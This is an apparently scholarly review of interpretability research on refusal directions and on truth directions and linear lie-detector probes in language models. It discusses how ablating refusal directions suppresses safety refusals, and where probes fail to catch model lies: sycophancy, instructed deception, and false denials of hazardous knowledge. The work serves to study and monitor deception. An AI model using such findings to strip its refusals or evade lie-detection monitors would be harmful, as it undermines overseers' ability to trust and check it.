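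Over-refusal seems to have a more complicated structure than refusal of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the leading principal component accounted for more of the variation in activations among refused harmful requests than among over-refusals, which needed substantially more components to account for 80% of it. Joad and colleagues separately found that the direction separating refused from answered benign requests had a mean cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction separating refused harmful requests from answered benign ones. Both results come from measuring activations rather than changing them, and an axis along which activations vary a great deal may have little influence on refusal.

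### Refusal in other languages

If the extra directions were essential to refusal, one might expect them to matter in every language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tested a version of this idea with translated prompts in 18 languages. In each of three models, they fitted five perpendicular directions, starting from a refusal direction computed in English. They then measured the margin for each direction, which is how much further along it harmful prompts lay than harmless ones.

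The main direction carried over to other languages in all three models, though less strongly in Llama. Its margin fell from 9.7 in English to 5.3 across other languages in Qwen2.5 7B, from 6.1 to 3.8 in Aya Expanse 8B, and from 2.8 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B. Outside English, the other four directions had margins near or below zero. The second direction's margin was −0.9 in Qwen and −0.4 in Aya, meaning that harmless prompts lay further along it than harmful ones. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. In the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, even the main direction hardly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

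The test's design favoured that conclusion. From the description, the margin seems to be the difference between the two groups' average components along a direction. If so, the squared margins along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than the squared distance between the group averages, so a large margin along the main direction leaves little for the others. The fitting procedure also penalised any direction whose English margin was larger than the previous direction's. The researchers worked with stored activations and ablated nothing, so they didn't test whether the smaller directions affect refusal in French or Korean.

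### One axis, several mechanisms or a shared core?

Some of the disagreement over the number of refusal directions is about what to count. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over a behaviour. For refusals that come from safety training, they find one dimension is enough, although several different directions give comparable control. The cone experiments instead measure how large a region of working directions a model contains. The two counts can both be correct, because a model may contain many working directions even if one is enough for control.

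The simplest explanation is that refusal depends on a single axis and the other directions influence refusal by acting on it. This fits the steering results, the way perpendicular directions weaken each other in later layers, and Pan and colleagues' finding that smaller directions act on a dominant one. It fits less well with the representationally independent directions, which reduce refusals without weakening r, and with the non-safety refusals that remain after ablating a safety direction. A single axis could still exist in the last tenth of the network, where the search did not enforce independence, but it would be different from r, which Arditi and colleagues deliberately took from earlier layers.

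Wollschläger and colleagues prefer the explanation that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. The independent directions are the best evidence for it, particularly because ablating them together reduces refusal more than ablating any one. But if each mechanism could produce refusals alone, ablating r would be much less effective than it is. The evidence for combined effects also comes from only one small model, and the search for independent directions was unstable enough that the researchers trained five candidates for each and kept the best.

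A shared core with variants fits the widest range of results. It explains why directions from different categories can all cause refusals, but of different kinds, and why ablating a safety direction removes nearly all safety refusals but only some of the others. Joad and colleagues favour this explanation, and despite the errors in their counts, it's the most plausible of the three for refusal in general. Wang and Miehling also find that the geometry of refusal depends heavily on context and can be much more complex than a single direction.

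For harmful requests alone, it is less clear whether the independent directions are variants that each handle a particular kind of harm or whether they all contribute a little to every refusal. One could find out by ablating them one at a time and sorting the requests that the model then answers by type of harm. The directions would be variants if, for example, one mostly affected requests about fraud and another requests about weapons. If each affected the same mixture of requests, the model would more likely be adding up several general signals.

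## Why does truth take two directions once sentences are negated?

Research on truth directions began as a search for a lie detector. A model can output a false statement even when its activations carry evidence that the statement is false, so researchers trained classifiers to label statements as true or false from the activations alone. The classifiers worked on new topics but failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger and colleagues proposed a second truth direction to explain that failure.

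### The failure on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they filled in sentences from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by taking the value from another row. They then trained a small neural network to label the sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about cities, for example. Its average accuracy was 71% with one language model and 83% with another. When the researchers gave the first model a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether sentences were true, it did little better than chance.

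Hardly any of those sentences contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained similar classifiers on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three late layers of the model.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, another topic's negations in training |
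|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Five of the six classifiers in the third column did worse than that. The scores in the last column are also poor, considering that those classifiers had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement.

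Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had learned a property that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general. One candidate they suggested was "true and contains no negation". That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that detected this property would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. To score 37%, a classifier has to detect something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

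### What changed when the training included negations

Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested in *The Geometry of Truth* that "close association" might be such a property. Beijing and China are closely associated, and "Beijing is in China" is true. The two names are just as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China", but that statement is false. A direction for close association would therefore separate true from false statements in both groups, with true statements scoring higher than false ones when affirmative and lower when negated.

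Another possible explanation is the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on affirmative statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and probability are positively correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. A probe that had learned to detect only probability would therefore fail in much the same way as the early lie detectors.

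Neither property helps much when a probe is trained on affirmative and negated statements together, because each property's answers are correct for one group and wrong for the other. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on negated as well as affirmative statements about cities, the probes generalised better to other datasets. Most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes might just have learned to handle "not".

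Another pair of datasets makes that explanation less likely. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to a training set of "x is larger than y" statements also improved generalisation, although neither set contains negations. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on these number comparisons correctly labelled over 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements, even though number comparisons and statements about Spanish vocabulary have little in common apart from being true or false.

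Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, true statements about cities separated from false ones along one axis when the statements were affirmative and along a roughly perpendicular axis when they were negated. This could reflect a general truth direction mixed with something else, or two narrow directions, one for each kind of statement. Their experiments did not settle which explanation was right.

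### The equation for an activation

Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation a of each statement as a sum of three terms:

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p_i t_P

The subscript i identifies the dataset. Each dataset covers one topic in one polarity, so affirmative and negated statements about cities form separate datasets. The vector μ_i is the mean activation over dataset i. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the label p_i is +1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The label p_i differs from the polarity direction p, which is a vector. All the datasets share the same general truth direction t_G and polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P, which are also vectors.

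For an affirmative statement, p_i = 1, and the last two terms become τ(t_G + t_P). For a negated one, p_i = −1, and they become τ(t_G − t_P). The affirmative and negated truth directions are therefore

t_A = t_G + t_P

t_N = t_G − t_P

The researchers fit t_G and t_P by least squares, minimizing the squared differences between the actual and approximated activations. If every dataset is the same size and half true, the solution reduces to simple averages: t_A is half the difference between the mean true and mean false activations among affirmative statements, and t_N is the same quantity among negated ones. Adding and subtracting the two formulas above gives t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2, the average of the two vectors, and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2, half their difference.

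### Truth, polarity and their interaction

Statisticians call an effect an interaction when it depends on the combination of two factors. The vector t_P captures an interaction between truth and polarity, because its sign in the equation is the product τp_i. The next table shows this product for four statements about Paris.

| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p_i | Product, τp_i |
|---|---|---|---|
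| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is +1 for both statements about France and −1 for both statements about Japan, so it indicates whether the statement would be true without the "not". This fits the idea of close association, since Paris and France are associated whether or not the sentence is negated. A model could produce the t_P component from the location of Paris alone, but it has to combine that location with the "not" to produce the t_G component.

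The polarity direction p is a third contrast, which separates the first two rows of the table from the last two, whether the statements are true or false. It has no separate term in the equation because it is part of the means μ_i. The mean activation for affirmative statements about cities differs from the mean for negated ones, and much of that difference is due to polarity. The researchers centre the data by subtracting each dataset's mean from its activations. This makes both means zero and removes the polarity contrast.

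In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) calls t_P the polarity direction but computes it as the difference between t_A and t_N, which is the interaction.

Confusing polarity with truth has also caused a probe to fail. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without truth labels. It uses pairs of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe so that its probabilities for the two add up to 1. Within such a pair τ and p_i both change sign, so a probe that detects the word "not" meets the condition as well as one that detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with small neural networks as probes. At the last layer, the probe had learned polarity almost perfectly. Its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, but its accuracy at telling true from false was 55%.

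### Why a probe for affirmative statements can reverse

Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.2), and all the dataset means are zero. The affirmative truth direction is then t_A = (1, 1.2), and the negated one is t_N = (1, −1.2). The next table gives the mean activation for each class of statement and two scores, which are its dot products with t_G and t_A. Difference-in-means would give t_A if it were computed from affirmative statements alone.

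| Class | Mean activation | Score with t_G | Score with t_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.2) | 1 | 2.44 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.2) | −1 | −2.44 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.2) | 1 | −0.44 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.2) | −1 | 0.44 |

Along t_G, the true class always scores higher than the false class, for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_A, true affirmative statements score much higher than false ones, but false negated statements score higher than true ones. A probe along t_A would do very well in training on affirmative statements and then worse than chance on negated ones.

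The general condition comes from the dot product of t_A and t_N:

t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The cross terms cancel, so this holds even if t_G and t_P aren't perpendicular. In the example it gives 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, the score of the true negated class. If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative and a probe along t_A reverses on negated statements. If they are the same length, the result is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is shorter, the probe still works on negated statements, with a smaller margin.

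These results are for class means. Individual activations scatter around the means, so when the two negated means are close together, the classes overlap and the reversal is only partial. A probe trained on uncentred activations may also have a threshold that doesn't suit negated statements. If the polarity contrast pushes them all to one side of the threshold, accuracy moves back towards 50%. Both effects could help explain why the classifiers in Levinstein and Herrmann's study scored around 40% on negated statements rather than close to zero. However, those classifiers weren't linear, so the formula applies to them only loosely.

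Vicidomini provides a cleaner case from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415. t_A had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. t_G reached 0.954 on the negated statements. If t_G and t_P were perpendicular in this model, a cosine of −0.415 would make t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

In Bürger and colleagues' tests on LLaMA3-8B, true and false negated statements did not separate well along t_A, and their order did not clearly reverse either. Under the formula, this suggests that t_G and t_P have similar lengths. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found roughly this balance at the same layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, where each vector explained about a third of the truth-related variance, though the balance differs at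 other layers. The perpendicular axes in Marks and Tegmark's plot also fit this case, because t_A · t_N is zero exactly when t_G and t_P are equally long.

### One general direction or two narrow ones?

The vectors t_A and t_N span the same plane as t_G and t_P, and each pair determines the other, so the equation alone can't show whether a model has a general truth direction or two narrow ones. Suppose a model had two unrelated directions, (1, 0) for affirmative statements and (0, 1) for negated ones. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), would separate true from false in both groups, and the method would report it as t_G. Such an average exists unless t_A and t_N are exactly opposite. A high AUROC along t_G on affirmative and negated statements is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth in general.

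Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", which belong to neither group, provide better evidence. Bürger and colleagues took these statements from Marks and Tegmark's study and projected the model's activations for them onto the plane. True and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. If the model had only an affirmative and a negated direction, one would expect the comparisons to separate along t_A like other affirmative statements, since they contain no "not". Bürger and colleagues describe the plane by t_G and t_P for this reason.

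In the older LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false number comparisons separated along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements, as if "smaller" were a kind of negation. A direction for "the first number is bigger" would have this effect, because a bigger first number makes "larger" statements true and "smaller" statements false. In LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction. So truth can interact with wording other than "not", and a different pair of opposite phrasings might produce a different interaction direction.

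Results on compound sentences also support a general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues built conjunctions on the pattern "It is the case both that … and that …". They chose the two halves independently, each with a probability of about 71% of being true, so that about half of the conjunctions were true (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). They also built disjunctions with "or". A single direction trained on affirmative and negated statements separated true from false compounds better than one trained on affirmative statements alone. Adding compounds to the training data improved the separation only slightly. Training on negated statements therefore helped with sentences that contained no negation, which is hard to explain if it had only added a narrow direction for negated statements.

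### How many dimensions the activations show

The main experiment used six topics: the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, the symbols of chemical elements, the classes of animals, the countries where inventors lived, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had 164 to 1,496 affirmative statements, each paired with a negated version. Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P on five topics and tested them on the sixth.

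At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements combined. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The equation predicts this, because a true statement should score higher than a false one along t_P if both are affirmative, and lower if both are negated.

To look for further dimensions, the researchers measured how much variance each principal component explained. They first centred each dataset, which removed differences of topic and polarity. Then they averaged the true and false statements separately within each dataset, so that variation unrelated to truth would mostly cancel.

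The first component accounted for about 60% of the variance in these averages when all the statements were affirmative, and the others accounted for much less. Once negated statements were included, it took two components to account for more than 60% of it. Those two components were nearly parallel to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations of the affirmative and negated statements produced no clear third component.

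The two components accounted for 60% of the variance only after centring and averaging. In the raw activations, they accounted for about 10%. This is consistent with the theory, because a model reading a sentence about zinc has to represent much more than whether the sentence is true.

More seriously, the averaging left very few points to analyse. Six affirmative datasets give twelve averages, one for the true statements and one for the false statements in each dataset. After centring, the false average in a balanced dataset is the negative of the true one, so at most six of the twelve averages are linearly independent. The analysis of affirmative statements therefore could not have found more than six dimensions, even though the activations have 4,096. Including the negated datasets raises the limit to twelve.

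Averaging also erases differences among the true statements within a dataset. Suppose a model represented the truth of familiar facts along one direction and the truth of obscure facts along another, and every dataset contained the same mixture of the two. Each average would combine the directions in the same proportions, and the analysis would find a single component. The analysis measures how the gap between true and false varies across datasets. Finding two components means that most of this variation follows polarity.

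Up to 40% of the variance in the averages lies outside the two main components. Some of it probably comes from features that correlate with truth in only one topic, and true and false statements about cities remain separable after the plane is projected out. Bürger and colleagues took equal numbers of statements from each topic partly to keep such features from distorting t_G.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reformulated CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and extends to several features at once. Using this method on Llama-2-7B, they replicated the finding that truth and polarity share a subspace. The method learns from pairs of inputs with opposite values of a feature and doesn't need labels for which statement in a pair is true, so the result is less likely to come from fitting directions to truth labels.

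### A lie detector with one truth direction

Bürger and colleagues used their findings to build a classifier that projects an activation onto t_G and the polarity direction p, then applies logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the two resulting numbers. The classifier doesn't use t_P.

The second number, the polarity score, is included because affirmative and negated statements can need different thresholds. Suppose that along t_G true affirmative statements score 3 and false ones 1, while true negated statements score 1 and false ones −1. Each kind can be separated with its own threshold, but no single threshold works for both, because false affirmative statements and true negated ones both score 1. If the polarity score is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, subtracting it from the truth score gives 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one,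 so a single threshold of 1 separates them.

The researchers compared their classifier with logistic regression on the full activations, difference-in-means, and CCS. Logistic regression learns a direction and a threshold together, while difference-in-means fixes the direction first and then learns a threshold. They trained all four on simple affirmative and negated statements. The table gives each classifier's average accuracy on topics left out of training and on role-play replies that LLaMA3-8B generated.

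| Classifier | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| t_G and p | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On unseen topics, logistic regression did about as well as the new classifier, but their results differed on role-play scenarios. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs a sale and knows the house has termites. A buyer asks about bugs, and the agent denies knowing of any. The researchers used 26 such scenarios, each with a matching version in which the model had no reason to lie, and generated four replies to each version.

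The role-play figures cover half of the resulting 208 replies. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and found 55 clearly truthful ones and 49 clear lies. The other 104 were ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to classify. On 18 replies that he judged to be ambiguous lies, the new classifier's accuracy fell to 59%, below the 68% for logistic regression. In one of these, the model admitted to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago". Evasions like this are also common when people lie, and a practical detector would have to handle them.

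A classifier might also score well by detecting a motive to lie in the prompt, since the model mostly lied when given one and told the truth otherwise. The researchers checked this on honest replies to prompts that gave a motive. The classifier labelled 82% of these correctly, averaged over repeated training runs. This is some evidence that it responds to the reply itself, but there were only six such replies.

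When the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with half of each true, the t_P terms cancel and difference-in-means gives 2t_G. The top two classifiers in the table therefore use nearly the same direction and differ mainly in whether they include p. Adding p raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on unseen topics and 3.3 on role-play, so most of the 15-point advantage over logistic regression in role-play must come from estimating the direction with averages.

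The AUROC figures are consistent with this. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, but with an AUROC of only about 0.86 along the direction from logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the logistic regression direction generalises less well because it is learned at the same time as the threshold. Their own classifier's threshold sometimes fails to generalise even when its direction does. On statements about cities, it made about 200 errors, almost all of them false statements labelled true, even though the AUROC along t_G was 1.

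The second truth direction is more useful for explaining the old failure than for detecting lies. Someone training a detector needs to include negated statements so that t_P cancels out of the estimate, and can then ignore t_P. Bürger and colleagues note that a nonlinear classifier using both t_G and t_P might do better, but they did not build one.

### Why "at least" two dimensions

Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. The second appeared only when they included negated statements. Their data did not include questions, predictions or conditional sentences, and any of these might reveal another dimension.

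Simple statements may also have further structure. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". If truth and falsehood were the two ends of a single axis, these directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. The paper reports that they were less opposed than that on average across 16 models, and least opposed for the probe that generalised best. It concludes that truth and falsehood are related but distinct. But the probes sort statements into more than two classes, which could also explain the result. If true and false statements share a feature that the remaining class lacks, both directions will include it, and they won't be opposites even if a single axis separates true from false.

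All of this evidence comes from reading activations. Bürger and colleagues did not change any, and they list the effect of intervening on the plane as a question for future work. Their results show that one can read a statement's truth from t_G and the truth of the claim without its "not" from t_P, but not whether the model uses both directions, one, or neither when it answers a question.

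## Does the two-dimensional account of truth hold across layers, models and kinds of statement?

Bürger and colleagues found their truth plane at one layer of each model, using short factual statements without instructions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and varied the difficulty of the statements and the prompt. Other researchers have tested invented facts, facts that a model probably doesn't know, and lies.

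### How the two directions change from layer to layer

The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separated new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked the false ones above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too.

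The balance between the two truth directions shifted over the same layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. If the directions are perpendicular, their shares are proportional to their squared lengths, so t_P is about 1.9 times as long as t_G at layer 7. A probe trained on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones when t_P is longer than t_G, so the shares explain both the early reversal and its later disappearance.

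Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They also say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but that can't be quite right, because the probe's training statements were all affirmative and polarity could not have separated true from false. Since t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not", its early lead suggests that by layer 7 the model has linked Paris to France but has barely begun to take the "not" into account.

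None of this contradicts Bürger and colleagues' results for LLaMA3-8B, which came from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues also found two strong directions. But testing one layer per model can show only that the plane appears in different models, not that it persists across the layers of any one model. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. Poulis and colleagues applied this rule to nine kinds of statement and got different layers for different kinds, so another dataset could have led Bürger and colleagues to a layer where one direction dominated.

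The transition may occur at a different depth in other models. Poulis and colleagues report the variance shares only for Llama-3.1-8B, where t_G had the larger share by the halfway point. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini measured layer 14 of 28, also halfway, and the cosine of −0.415 between t_A and t_N means that t_P was still longer there. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers mostly did worse than chance on negated statements at three late layers of LLaMA 30b, which would be surprising if t_G were dominant by then. That comparison is loose because the model is older and the classifiers weren't linear. The evidence for a transition is strong in Llama-3.1-8B, but its timing in other models is still unknown.

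### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also wrote statements that take several steps to check, such as that exactly two of the cities on a list are in a certain country. With two cities on the list, probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, perhaps because the model can check each city without counting. The AUROC fell to about 0.8 with three cities and changed little with five.

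A probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Part of the difference between true and false in the longer lists therefore lies along a direction that the probe trained on shorter lists didn't find. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether this direction lies in the plane of t_G and t_P.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step calculations averaged 0.96 on simple factual statements but did much worse on calculations with two or three steps. The harder statements were also longer. The researchers did not check whether the models could answer them, and if a model never works out the answer, there is no truth direction for a probe to find.

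The prompt also affects the probe direction. Most studies give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct and ends with "Answer:". For simple facts, the two prompts gave almost perpendicular probe directions. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions.

When the researchers kept the question but removed the "Answer" cue, the directions were again close to those for bare statements. An irrelevant opening line, with "Answer:" at the end, also changed the directions, but less than a question about correctness did. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation just before the model replies, where a probe may pick up the coming "yes" or "no".

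Nearly perpendicular probes can give almost identical scores, so the angle between them doesn't by itself show that there are extra dimensions. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both scores depend almost entirely on the first axis, and their correlation is above 0.999.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of correlation, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, to predict how well a truth probe trained on one dataset would work on another. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Probe transfer is therefore better evidence of how many dimensions truth has than the angle between two probes.

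The prompt's effect on probe transfer was uneven. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements about single facts to the question prompt, the probes lost accuracy sharply at certain layers. Arithmetic probes lost less accuracy. The question also improved transfer between tasks in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on two-step calculations transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 with any of the instructions tested. Asking a model to judge a statement may bring different kinds of truth closer to a common direction.

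### Are "true" and "false" separate directions?

Another candidate for a second dimension, unrelated to negation, comes from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The paper finds "is true" and "is false" directions using data that includes a third class of statements, which the model has no basis for classifying as true or false because they contain invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Each direction separates its own class from the other two. The paper uses a measure called effective rank to summarise how far the two directions are from being exact opposites.

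The ordinary rank of two vectors is 1 if they lie on the same line and 2 if they don't, even if they miss it by a hair. Effective rank changes smoothly between those values. A common definition uses the singular values s1 and s2, which measure how far the pair of vectors extends along its two main perpendicular axes. Dividing each by their sum gives two proportions, q1 and q2, and then

effective rank = exp(−q1 ln q1 − q2 ln q2)

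Two vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 1 if they are exact opposites and 2 if they are perpendicular. The paper reports 1.73 for a standard classifier that reads the last token and 1.93 for its own method, which can use any token in the statement.

The third class alone could produce numbers like these. Suppose the mean activation is (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, −h) for statements with invented names. True and false statements then differ only along the first axis, and the second axis only marks whether the names are invented. The direction that separates true statements from the rest is their mean minus the average of the other two means, which is (1.5, h/2). The same calculation for false statements gives (−1.5, h/2). The next table shows the effect of increasing h.

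| h | "Is true" direction | "Is false" direction | Cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −0.8 | 1.75 |
| 1.73 | (1.5, 0.87) | (−1.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1.93 |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2 |

When h is 1.73, the three classes are equally far apart and the effective rank is 1.93, the same as the paper's higher figure. The match may be partly luck, since the paper's classifiers don't use differences between means and the paper may define effective rank differently. But three equally distinct classes should give a value of about 1.93, so that figure doesn't show that truth and falsehood lie on different axes.

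The third class would add this dimension even if no statements were negated, whereas t_P appears only when some are. A dataset with negations and invented names might need three dimensions: t_G, t_P and one for whether the model recognises the names. The effective rank could not have detected a third dimension, because it is calculated from only two vectors and so can't exceed 2.

The paper also tested Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which uses t_G and the polarity direction p, with an added option to abstain. It still often labelled statements with invented names true or false with high confidence. A standard classifier trained on true statements, false statements and statements with invented names did substantially better from the same last-token activations. Some of the improvement must come from training on the invented names, but the result also suggests that t_G and p miss information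 about whether the model recognises a name.

### Does the number of dimensions depend on what the model knows?

Vicidomini's 2026 preprint claims that it does. Vicidomini, an independent researcher working alone, studied 14 models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. He or she took pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and found the axis along which these differences are largest. The preprint then compares the AUROC along this axis with that of a trained linear probe. A large gap supposedly means that truth has spread over more dimensions.

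Vicidomini measured each model's knowledge by giving it the beginnings of 200 factual sentences and counting how many it completed correctly. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Facts completed | AUROC, single axis | AUROC, trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
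| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

According to Vicidomini, the gap shrinks within each family as the models' knowledge increases. This holds for the two Llama models, but the gap grows in the Granite models and the two smallest Qwen models. The Gemma chat model has slightly less knowledge than the original but a far smaller gap. Many of the differences are smaller than the sampling error, which Vicidomini puts at about 0.02 for a dataset of this size.

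A more basic problem is that the trained probe also uses a single direction, so the gap shows how much a different direction improves on the axis of largest difference, not how many dimensions there are. The same objection applies to the preprint's most striking result, a gap of 0.203 for a mix of two unlike collections of facts. The probe's AUROC there was 0.841, so a fairly good common direction existed, but it wasn't the axis of largest difference.

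The preprint does give a useful warning that the result can depend on where activations are read. Each sentence ended with a full stop, so both sentences in a pair had the same last token. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, the average gap in six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, and truth seemed almost one-dimensional. But the last token was then the answer itself, so the axis partly reflected which word ended the sentence.

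To test the idea properly, one could separate the facts a model knows from those it doesn't and fit truth directions to each group. If the known facts needed only one direction and the unknown ones needed several, the number of dimensions would depend on what the model knows.

### Lies in conversation

The probes discussed so far classified statements that researchers wrote, but a lie detector has to classify a model's own replies, often in a conversation that gives the model a reason to lie. Ying and colleagues tested probes on both in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on true and false statements of any one of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

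In one set of lies, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so false statements counted as complying and true ones as lies. Because this reversed the labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0 on the second set. A score near chance suggests that the prompt changed what the probe could detect.

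*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Ying and colleagues cite, found that probes track the answer a model has been told to give rather than the facts. An instruction to lie may therefore affect the model's representation of truth much as the word "not" does. If so, a direction for the interaction between truth and instructions could exist alongside t_P.

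Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the data, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. So a general direction exists, even though probes trained on narrower data miss it. Similarly, including negated statements in the training data lets a probe find t_G.

Chat training also affects this geometry. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on the sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

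Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a second dimension helps detect lies. They restricted a probe to a truth direction and a polarity direction, then applied it to four kinds of lies that models tell in conversation. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the restricted probe had an average AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary linear probe.

The average is close to chance, but scores varied widely between kinds of lie. At the deeper of the two layers tested, the restricted probe scored 0.80 when the model lied about being human or an AI. It scored 0.15 when the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task, so it mostly rated those lies as more honest than the truthful replies. The polarity direction did not prevent this reversal, presumably because the lies and truthful replies differed in more than the use of "not".

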